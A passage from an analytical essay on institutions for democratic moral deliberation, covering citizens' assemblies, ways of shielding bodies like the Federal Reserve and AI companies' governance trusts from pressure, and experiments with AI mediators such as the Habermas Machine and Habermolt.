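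Politicians have acted on many of the recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies had an effect, in whole or in modified form. Seven of the 14 recommendations on care did so. Of the 45 housing proposals counted in Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*, 20 led to changes. The government created scholarships for student nurses and raised salaries in the care sector by about 12 percent on average. Carnegie UK also lists a ban on smartphones in schools from 2025, after one assembly proposed a partial ban and a later group proposed a total one.

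These figures probably overstate the assemblies' influence. Mehr Demokratie campaigns for this kind of democracy, and its total includes recommendations that politicians changed before adopting. Velghe and colleagues also note that some early recommendations asked for things that already existed or were too vague to turn into law. Politicians who were already raising care salaries would have had reason to credit the citizens. Mechtilde Neuens, a member of parliament who had once taken part in the dialogue, told the regional broadcaster BRF that some recommendations cannot be carried out and others take longer than the year allowed.

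The largest burden on the institution so far seems to have been the demand on staff time. The parliament originally planned one to three assemblies a year. Following up several sets of recommendations at once was too much work for the staff and the Council, so the parliament cut the number to five per parliamentary term. Follow-up is slow even for narrow subjects. According to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss IV*, the committee received the recommendations on emotional skills in November 2024 and finished dealing with them in March 2026.

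The parliament has also gained more influence over the agenda. At first, a topic proposed by the public needed 100 signatures, but few reached that number, and the parliament dropped the requirement. It also required the Council to take at least one topic from the parliament's governing bureau. BRF reported that the Council could choose from three suggestions and that every party supported the changes. Velghe and colleagues think citizens might usefully advise on subjects that politicians are about to decide, but they also think the parliament's influence over the agenda needs watching. Politicians are more likely to listen to an assembly when they helped choose its topic, but the assembly is then less likely to raise topics they would rather avoid.

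Ostbelgien has shown that a government can keep assemblies going for seven years and that politicians will keep responding to them. It provides less evidence about deep moral disagreement, because most of its topics concern public services, on which people with different values can often agree. Sustained participation also hasn't given everyone equal influence. Velghe and colleagues found that people who are new to politics or public speaking don't always gain enough confidence from one assembly to take more control of the process.

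### Lafont's objection and Landemore's reply

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting assemblies decide for everyone else. Suppose 70 percent of a country's citizens oppose a cap on automation, as do 70 of an assembly's 100 members. After six weekends of deliberation, 60 members favour the cap. Supporters of the assembly might tell a citizen who still opposes the cap that she would have changed her mind if she had been there. Lafont replies that the members resembled the public only until they deliberated. The citizen hasn't heard their reasons, can't hold them to account, and has no particular grounds for thinking she would share their new opinion. If she must obey anyway, she is deferring blindly. She might also have been one of the 40 members who heard all the evidence and still opposed the cap.

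Sampling error makes this worse. If a share *p* of an assembly of *n* people votes for something, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 60 votes out of 100, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points. For Ireland's 51–38 vote, it is about 10 points on a share of 57 percent, so a different 89 people from the same population could well have chosen another replacement. These margins assume that the members are a simple random sample. Balancing the membership may reduce the error somewhat, but it does not correct for people who refuse the invitation.

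Lafont would keep assemblies and use them to start or improve public debate, for instance by showing the majority that well-informed people reached a different conclusion. Ireland's assembly more or less did this, since its arguments went to a parliamentary committee and then to every voter.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give assemblies much more power. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that millions of people cannot all deliberate together, so a few will always act for the rest. Members of parliament, like assembly members, change their minds after debates that most voters never follow, and elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. Citizens can authorize such a system in advance, follow its work, submit their own arguments and demand a referendum on the result. On this view, citizens need not defer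 to an assembly blindly, and deferring to one is no stranger than deferring to a legislature. Landemore helped govern the French convention, so she has unusual experience of how such bodies work and a stake in their reputation.

Her comparison with parliaments is a good reply to anyone who thinks elected politicians are obviously legitimate and assemblies obviously aren't. But voters can punish politicians at the next election, and they can't do that to assembly members who have gone home. A referendum meets Lafont's objection more directly because the public decides, but it also lets parties, advertising and turnout influence the result again. The more an assembly's conclusion depends on outsiders accepting it for themselves, the less choosing members by lottery can protect it from competition.

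Lafont's objection is strongest on moral questions, because later events can't show the losing side that it was wrong. It resembles the complaint that an AI's moral verdict has no authority over people who cannot see the reasons for it. Assemblies are in a better position than the AI, because their members have no special training, reached their conclusions within a few weekends, and can explain how. A legislature that published those explanations and answered them, as Ostbelgien's must when it rejects a recommendation, would let other citizens judge the reasoning for themselves. This seems better than either ignoring assemblies or obeying them.

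### Moral questions with a rival involved

Neither Ireland nor France had to worry that its citizens' decisions would make another country richer or stronger. Ostbelgien's assembly made recommendations that cost money, but they did not put the region behind a competitor. None of these governments asked an assembly to hold back an economic rival, or to accept slower growth while a rival pulled ahead.

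An assembly on the automation cap would have to consider the cost of waiting to automate while rival countries go ahead. Choosing members by lottery frees them from having to win votes, and a good facilitator can make sure that others hear them, but neither can remove this cost. A member could reasonably vote against the cap even if she thought her country would be better off if it and its rivals all adopted one.

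Time is the other difficulty. The French convention's 27 days of debate would almost fit into the month-long convention that MacAskill proposes, although its members also had time between sessions to read and reconsider. Turning their answer into law then took more than three years. If a country had waited from the convention's first session until the law's publication, growing at 2 percent a year while an initially equal rival grew at 30 percent (the rates used earlier), its share would have fallen from half to about 29 percent. More than nine-tenths of that time passed after the citizens had finished, so a faster assembly would have made very little difference.

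## Can an institution be shielded from economic and political pressure?

Choosing members by lot doesn't protect the assembly itself. A government that dislikes the recommendations can stop paying for the assembly, pick friendlier organizers or repeal the law behind it. Designers of institutions know several ways to make this harder, but each also makes it harder for the public to correct an institution that has gone wrong.

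### The devices of protection

An institution with its own income doesn't have to please whoever sets the budget. An office that spends £1.5 million a year could live off an endowment of about £38 million if it spent 4 percent of the fund annually. But nobody could cut off the money if the office wasted it.

Long fixed terms protect officials from being dismissed for unwelcome decisions, provided the law also limits the grounds for removal. If the terms aren't renewable, officials have no reason to court reappointment. But these protections also keep a poor appointee in office for years.

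When several parties appoint the members, no one of them can fill the body with its supporters. A government, an opposition and a supreme court might each choose a third of the members, for example. But the appointing parties may deadlock or settle on people too bland for anyone to oppose, and voters cannot tell whom to blame for the result.

Constitutional status protects an institution from ordinary majorities. The European Central Bank's independence, for instance, rests on a treaty that EU members can change only unanimously. Constitutional status would also protect a badly designed institution, so it is the device closest to lock-in.

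Limits on what money may buy can shield an institution by restricting everyone who might put pressure on it. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that success in one area of life should not buy success in another. He lists "blocked exchanges", things that people may not sell, including political office, verdicts in criminal trials and exemption from military service. One of his examples is the American Civil War draft, which at first let men buy an exemption for $300. For a citizens' assembly, the rules might ban paying members or buying time to present evidence. But somebody has to decide which payments count as buying influence, and could use that power against critics. People can also buy influence in other ways, such as by funding the research that experts later present.

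### Three offices for future generations

Israel, Hungary and Wales each created an office to speak for people who cannot yet vote. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in most areas outside defence and foreign policy. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, which came close to a veto because a long enough delay could keep a bill from passing.

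The commission was part of the Knesset and relied on it for money and staff. Knesset members complained about its cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later repealed the law. The fixed term protected Shoham while he served, but his opponents could close the office by not replacing him.

In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as the country's first ombudsman for future generations. His election required a two-thirds vote, which normally takes support from more than one party, and his term was six years. He could investigate complaints, inspect documents and sites, join court cases and press authorities to halt damaging projects. The state budget funded his office.

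In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote, so it could meet the two-thirds requirement alone, although the rule was meant to require agreement among several parties. It passed a new constitution, in force from 2012, which replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single commissioner for fundamental rights. A deputy commissioner is now responsible for protecting the interests of future generations, but depends on the commissioner for most formal action. The same reform cut short the term of the data protection commissioner. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, which requires data protection authorities to be independent, but Fülöp's office had no such guarantee from outside Hungary.

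The Welsh office has lasted longest. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, Welsh ministers appoint a commissioner for one seven-year term and provide a budget of roughly £1.5 million a year. The commissioner advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. Those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations or explain why not, but the commissioner cannot fine them or block a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so the government might have dropped it even without her campaign.

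The Welsh parliament could abolish the commissioner's office by ordinary legislation. It has had less reason to do so than the Knesset had, because a commissioner who can only advise rarely stops politicians from doing what they want. The two offices with stronger powers both lost them within about five years, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

### Central banks and the pressure on the Federal Reserve

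Central banks are the strongest case of insulation, since they make decisions that cost people jobs and money, and most rich countries have deliberately put them beyond the direct control of elected politicians. Economists justify this with a simple model. Suppose a government dislikes inflation, π, but gains when inflation is higher than people expected, πᵉ, because the surprise briefly creates jobs. If *b* measures how much it values those jobs, its loss is

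$$L=\tfrac12\pi^2-b(\pi-\pi^e)$$

The government does best by setting π = *b*. People anticipate this and expect inflation of *b*, so it doesn't surprise them and employment doesn't rise. With *b* = 4, inflation is 4 percent. Handing the decision to an official who cares half as much about the jobs created by surprise inflation would cut inflation to 2 percent without reducing employment.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen objected that strong financial interests opposed to inflation may produce both the independence and the low inflation. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and official inflation later passed 85 percent, though rising energy prices contributed.

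The US Federal Reserve has several of these protections. It funds itself, mostly from interest on the securities it holds. The president nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered 14-year terms, only two of which normally expire during a four-year presidential term, and the president may remove a governor only "for cause". The Second Bank of the United States, an earlier central bank, was also independent but did not survive. Private shareholders chose 20 of its 25 directors. Andrew Jackson, who could not control the bank, vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and voters re-elected him later that year.

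In August 2025, President Donald Trump tried to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (June 2026), five of the nine Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. They held that Trump should have given her notice and a chance to respond, that judges can review his reasons, and that the limit on removing governors is constitutional. The majority pointed out that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would keep that in mind when voting.

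The ruling left open whether Trump may eventually fire Cook. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the justices declined to define "cause" fully and left the facts to the lower courts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the ruling and another decision the Court issued the same day.

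That decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, went the other way by six votes to three. It struck down the similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that the reasoning extends to other agencies, including those for labour relations and product safety. The Fed was exempted largely because the founding generation had also created independent national banks. A new American agency for moral deliberation would have no such historical precedent. If it exercised executive power, Congress probably could not protect its leaders from dismissal.

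The pressure continued after the ruling. In October Trump appointed a committee to investigate Cook, and The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that the committee planned a closed four-hour hearing at the White House. Her lawyers at first welcomed the chance to present the facts, but CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that one of them later said she had no legal obligation to appear. The hearing is now due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). The right to a hearing protects her less when the president chooses who conducts it, so her protection depends largely on whether judges examine the committee's conclusions closely.

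So far the Fed has not given Trump the lower interest rates he wants. It raised rates in September under Kevin Warsh, his choice for chairman, and in early December investors expected another rise within days, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). The same report describes repeated calls between Trump and Warsh that do not appear in Warsh's published calendars. Private pressure like this is hard for a court to detect or prevent.

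The Fed's independence makes it less accountable to voters. Higher interest rates can put people out of work, and voters cannot remove the officials who raise them. Many people accept this because Congress sets the Fed's goals and anyone can check the inflation figures. A body that deliberated about values would be choosing the goals itself, and there would be no such figures to check. The case for insulating central banks therefore applies only partly to such a body.

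### How the Amish decide on technology

Amish districts come closer to shielding deliberation about how to live. A district usually has 20 to 40 households, and its unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*, cover dress, schooling and technology. Twice a year, before communion, the baptized men and women meet, hear the ministers review the rules, and say whether they agree. If they are seriously divided, they postpone communion. They judge a machine mainly by what it would do to the community. Many districts let members ride in cars but not own them, because owners would live and work farther apart. Many also keep telephones out of the house but allow one in a shed at the end of the lane.

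In the 1960s, dairies began to insist that farmers use refrigerated bulk tanks, which normally needed electricity from the grid. Donald Kraybill's *The Riddle of Amish Culture* describes how the Amish in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, responded. A farmer who refused would have lost his best customers. Church leaders negotiated with the dairies and accepted tanks that ran on diesel engines and batteries, on condition that nobody collected milk on Sundays. The farmers stayed in business and kept the limits that mattered most to them, but market pressure forced the decision and roughly determined its timing.

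Agreement among so many people would be rare if they simply voted for what they preferred. In a district of 75 members, if each had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only 47 percent of the time. The Amish reach agreement because they teach members to yield to the group, and because people who cannot yield often leave or start a stricter or looser district. Relatives and neighbours may limit contact with those who break baptismal vows, a practice called shunning. Schooling usually ends at about 14, which makes it harder to earn a living outside. These practices keep the community together, but they also make some of the consent less free than it looks.

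The Amish have large families and few people leave, so their population grows fast enough to make up for whatever income their restrictions cost them. American law also helps, since the Supreme Court exempted Amish children from compulsory high school in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) and Congress has excused many Amish people from Social Security. The American army defends the Amish even though they refuse to fight, but a country that adopted the same attitude to military technology would have nobody to defend it.

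### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

AI companies face a version of the farmers' problem, with investors and rivals in place of the dairies. Anthropic's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a way to balance stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that the trustees had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

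*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The new shareholders have little say because the seven co-founders together cast 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can remove its own directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

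The founders limit the trust more seriously than the investors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the founders' special voting stock will disappear once most of them have left, and the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. The trust should then have more real power. Until then, the structure protects the founders' judgment from the market at least as much as it protects the trustees'.

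The trust also needs to use the powers it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted four trust-appointed seats out of seven in October, but the trustees had left one of them vacant since May. The trust's directors were therefore three of the six in office rather than a majority, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement was also still unpublished, so outsiders could not check how it might be changed.

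None of these voting rules removes the need for revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the offering at $131 billion. The offering would bring that cash to about $250 billion, less than a third of the commitments. Directors who care only about the mission would still need customers, and a long pause could leave the company unable to pay its suppliers. This may be one reason the company, in Mowshowitz's reading, does not intend to slow down on its own.

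OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but its early structure did not shield its board from economic pressure. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had full legal authority to fire him, but it could not make the employees stay, and without them the company would have been worth very little to the mission or to anyone else.

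OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business, which is a public benefit corporation. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Later share sales may have changed the Foundation's stake, but its control rests on special voting rights.

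At the time of the reorganization, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The Foundation also received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, so the size of its endowment depends on OpenAI's commercial success. If halting a model cut the share price by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. By contrast, the special stock held by Anthropic's trust carries no economic rights, so the trust has no endowment and no financial reason to keep the share price up.

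### Which protections held

| Case | Income | Appointment | Powers | Who can end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Knesset budget | Knesset, five years | Demand information, delay bills | Knesset majority | Closed after one term |
| Hungary's ombudsman | State budget | Two-thirds of parliament, six years | Investigate, go to court | Two-thirds of parliament | Merged into another office in 2012 |
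| Wales's commissioner | Welsh government | Ministers, seven years | Review and recommend | Welsh parliament | Survives with advisory powers |
| US Federal Reserve | Own earnings | President and Senate, 14 years | Set interest rates | Congress | Independent, under heavy pressure |
| Amish districts | Members' farms and businesses | Baptized members decide | Admit or refuse technology | Members, by leaving | Growing |
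| Anthropic's trust | No economic rights in its stock | Trustees choose successors | Elect most directors | Founders and employees together | In place after the share sale |
| OpenAI Foundation | Large stake in the company | Its own board | Appoint directors, halt releases | Its board, under state supervision | Controls the company on paper |

Limits on removal have held at the Fed, though by a single vote and only for now, because judges whom the president could not dismiss were willing to enforce them. Hungary's two-thirds rule failed as soon as one party could meet it alone, and a fixed term stopped protecting Israel's commission when the term ended. An independent income has spared the Fed from bargaining with Congress over its budget, but OpenAI's foundation shows that the source of the income matters as much as its size. Special voting stock has kept outside investors from taking control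 of either AI company, but it doesn't protect against employees who leave or suppliers who expect payment.

Legal devices also seem to need people with a strong interest in defending them. Lenders and businesses around the world would suffer if a president controlled American interest rates, and Amish parents defend the *Ordnung* because it governs their children's lives. An office for future generations depends on the goodwill of politicians it may annoy, because future generations have no votes or money to defend it. Like the Belgian citizens' council, which rests on an ordinary decree, such an office might do best to build a following among living people before it asks for stronger powers.

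Every device in the table also operates within a state that can enforce contracts and keep out invaders. A judge who can keep Cook in her job still cannot restrain a foreign rival.

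## Does AI mediation improve group deliberation?

Citizens' assemblies remain small and slow, however well the law protects them. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Collective Decisions* that in-person deliberation often has room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Researchers have therefore tried giving some of the work to language models. An AI mediator drafts, summarises or facilitates, while people supply the opinions and judge the result. An AI delegate takes part on behalf of one person, which leaves people a much smaller role than mediation does.

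### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested the best-known AI mediator, which they named the Habermas Machine (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The system imitates a caucus mediator, who talks to each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes writing a short private opinion, usually with a reason. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the five opinions. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each of the five would rank the drafts. The system then uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election, with a voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

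The five people then rank the leading drafts themselves, and their rankings determine the winner. Each person writes a private critique of the winning draft. The system drafts new versions that take the critiques into account, and the group votes again. Finally, each person chooses between the best original statement and the best revision. The whole round takes about 15 minutes, and the five never speak to each other.

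### The 2024 results

The experiments involved a total of 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent.

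The AI's statements were longer than the human mediators', but people endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. Outside readers found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the AI might not have outperformed professionals.

The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. In the main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can move the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one person switching in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

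When 372 people in a comparison experiment read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, their agreement did not change. But groups also converged when the human mediator had written the better statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically.

The system took minority opinions into account. On average, the minority made up 29 percent of a divided group. From the text of the group statements, the researchers estimated that the original versions gave minority opinions a weight of 29 percent, which rose to 36 percent after the critiques. But people's own positions still tended to move toward the majority, which grew in roughly 30 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

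The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023 with 200 people who resembled the UK population. They met online for three weekly sessions of an hour each and considered nine questions. On five of these, opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
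| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence of changed opinions is strongest for prisons and asylum, while opinions on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no sign that slanted AI statements had caused the shifts, but comparing opinions before and after cannot show how much the mediation contributed. The members heard no expert testimony, and the system cannot check facts. If all five people in a group wrongly believed that crime was rising, the group statement could repeat the mistake.

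These results come from an old system built on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that the researchers trained further on people's rankings. It did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model without this training, so the training apparently mattered more than general ability. Today's models are far more capable, so the 56 percent figure is a poor guide to how a new version would perform. Later researchers have also tried quite different designs.

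### Agreement on a text

People can endorse the same statement without having learned anything about what is right. If the five participants all owned automated factories, they might agree on a clear, balanced statement about who should own the machines. Vagueness can also produce agreement. Almost everyone could support "automation should benefit all of us", but a legislature could not use it to decide on a cap.

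*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses a related objection by Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that people should organize deliberation around reaching consensus. The paper adds that participants must be able to trace how a system has represented their contributions, and to challenge and change the result.

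A group statement written by the Habermas Machine can record that the members agree on one point and disagree on another, which could help a legislature see what it still has to decide. But the system selects drafts by how much people are likely to endorse them, and this criterion doesn't directly favor a precise account of a disagreement over a vague statement that people like.

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the problem. It describes a program for practising finding consensus. An AI first interviewed 90 Americans about their lives and their opinions on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. Students then drafted policies on these subjects, and a language model predicted how strongly each interviewee would support each draft. The students could revise a draft and see how the predictions changed.

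The researchers randomly divided 44 university students into two groups. One group could click on an interviewee to hear recordings of them explaining their experiences and reasons. The other saw only how many people were likely to support the draft. In both groups, average predicted support rose from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. The group that couldn't hear the reasons won as much predicted support by drafting vaguely, which one student described as "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning".

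But the students who heard the recordings reported understanding other people's perspectives better, scoring 5.60 on average against 4.72, and their drafts acknowledged opposing views almost twice as often. The groups did not differ significantly on the other learning measures. The sample was small, the interviewees never voted on the drafts, and the researchers measured the students only during the exercise and just after it. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to judge a mediator by approval ratings alone.

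*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Written mediation might not do this, because people who exchange paragraphs through a machine may never hear hesitation or distress in someone's voice, or learn to trust the people they disagree with. But they may also write more honestly when nobody they know is watching. Recordings like Agora's recover some of what writing loses, though the recorded speaker cannot reply to listeners.

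### Fishkin's trilemma

Fishkin argues that democratic reformers face a trilemma. They want political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation, but it is hard to have all three. A referendum can include millions of people and count their votes equally, though most of them will not study the question closely. Anyone can join an argument in an online forum, but organized groups may dominate it. Fishkin's own deliberative polls give a few hundred people an equal chance to think and speak, but leave out everyone else.

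*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, January 2026) considers whether AI could ease these conflicts. It begins with the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in several rounds of public consultation, and the new rules were widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

The paper argues that language models could allow more people to participate because they can read far more than a human mediator can. For a thousand residents, it suggests 100 virtual tables of ten people. The AI would find common ground at each table, then across each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, making it easier to notice if the AI had invented or dropped an opinion.

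But the experiments covered groups of only about five, and small errors could compound. If each of the three levels cut a minority's weight by a fifth, the final statement would give it about half the weight it deserved. Larger groups might also produce blander statements.

The Habermas Machine counts each person's predicted ranking equally, but the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about them.

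Someone also has to choose the voting rule. Suppose four people rate draft A at 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate draft B at 5. Draft A has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, and would win a ranked vote by four to one. Draft B would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. An earlier version of the system was tried with both averaging and protecting the most dissatisfied member. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's argument that such choices, along with the training data and the target that developers optimize, build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for.

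Whoever runs the mediator can also influence the outcome in simpler ways, such as by choosing the questions. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers vetted the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments. That is reasonable in a study, but a government could use the same power to keep awkward subjects off the agenda. An AI company that supplied the mediator for a debate about capping automation would have a large financial interest in the result. At the least, an independent body should choose the questions, publish the voting rule and be able to run the same opinions through a competitor's model.

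The paper's proposals for better deliberation go well beyond what the 2024 system could do. For example, an AI could answer factual questions from a balanced set of documents, or help people who struggle to express themselves put their views into words. Both would help people who lack time or education. But an assistant that helps someone express an opinion can also change that opinion, and people may trust the assistant more as they become familiar with it.

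All these benefits depend on participants being honest. If minority critiques gain extra weight, a participant has a reason to exaggerate her dislike of a statement. The volunteers in the experiments had little to gain by exaggerating, but a trade association whose members would lose billions under a cap on automation would have a strong reason to learn how the system responds and coach its supporters. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether participants would act in good faith when the political stakes are real. Mediation that works in an experiment may therefore work less well under competition.

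### Mapping disagreement

Some systems avoid the pressure toward a single text. On Polis, an online platform that governments in Taiwan and Australia have used, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The platform then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which ones they agree on. Large numbers of people can take part, but their votes reveal little about their reasons. Someone who votes against a cap on automation might think it too strict or too weak.

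*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses a language model to produce a short list of statements representing the range of opinion. The model can write new statements rather than only choose among those that participants submit. The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee that, in a list of *k* statements for *n* people, each statement represents about *n*/*k* people, and any group at least that large has a claim to representation if its members think sufficiently alike.

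Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, so that each statement represents 20. If 20 of them want to keep machines out of nursing, and all 20 would consider some possible statement an excellent account of their view, the guarantee ensures only that at least one of them gets a statement they consider excellent, and it would not cover a group of 19.

In practice the method can do much better than the guarantee requires. Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 Americans and condensed them into five statements. They then recruited another 100 people and matched each to a statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

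Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to control the total length of the list. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, giving the two opinions statements of equal length would be misleading. Under their rule, the nine would get nine-tenths of the space. The original guarantee also assumed that the language model predicted people's views perfectly. Boehmer and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee that holds when the model makes mistakes and weakens further as the mistakes grow.

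Legislators would learn much more from a list like this than from a yes-or-no poll, and they would still see where people disagree. They would not learn which view was right, and people who only submit their opinions have not had to reconsider them. The list therefore seems most useful at the start of an assembly, when members need to know what the public thinks, or later, to check whether a consensus statement has left anyone out.

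### Delegates for absent people

Christiano hoped that AI systems would compete on people's behalf so that people could deliberate. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, tested nearly the reverse by delegating deliberation to AI systems to free people for other things. Habermolt is a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks for new debates, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks possible consensus statements. It can also propose statements.

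By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. The researchers compared opinions that agents wrote from their notes with opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. Opinions written from notes averaged 0.745 on a similarity score where identical texts get 1, and those that followed an interview averaged 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make that user's opinions more distinctive.

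This is probably because agents fill gaps in their notes with whatever the language model would usually write. But the interview group had only 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. Similar wording also doesn't prove that an agent has misrepresented anyone, since many users may agree. A better test would compare what agents write with opinions their users wrote beforehand.

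Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the opinions into one statement, using two other language models as judges. The site's own method, voting among the agents, produced the statements that best represented them. A single model instructed to be specific produced the most practical proposals, but these represented the agents less well.

Users can correct what an agent writes in their name, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. The site emails users once a week about one of their agent's actions, so an active agent could misrepresent its owner many times before the owner noticed. Correcting the notes changes the agent's future contributions but not its earlier ones.

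Delegation also removes much of the point of deliberating. Agents can combine the opinions people already have, but people who don't take part don't hear arguments that might change their minds. They could read the result afterwards, and some may. If they don't, and a legislature follows the agents' recommendation on automation, Lafont's objection to citizens' assemblies would apply with more force, because not even a hundred citizens would have heard the reasons.

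### Public acceptance of AI-run deliberation

Even a good mediator is of little use if people refuse to take part or reject the result. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed a sample of 1,850 people that resembled the German adult population (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to people.

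Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. The differences were clear but small, at about 15 percent of a standard deviation for interest and 22 percent for expected quality. People were especially wary of AI that summarized or organized arguments, which is what most researchers want to use it for. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

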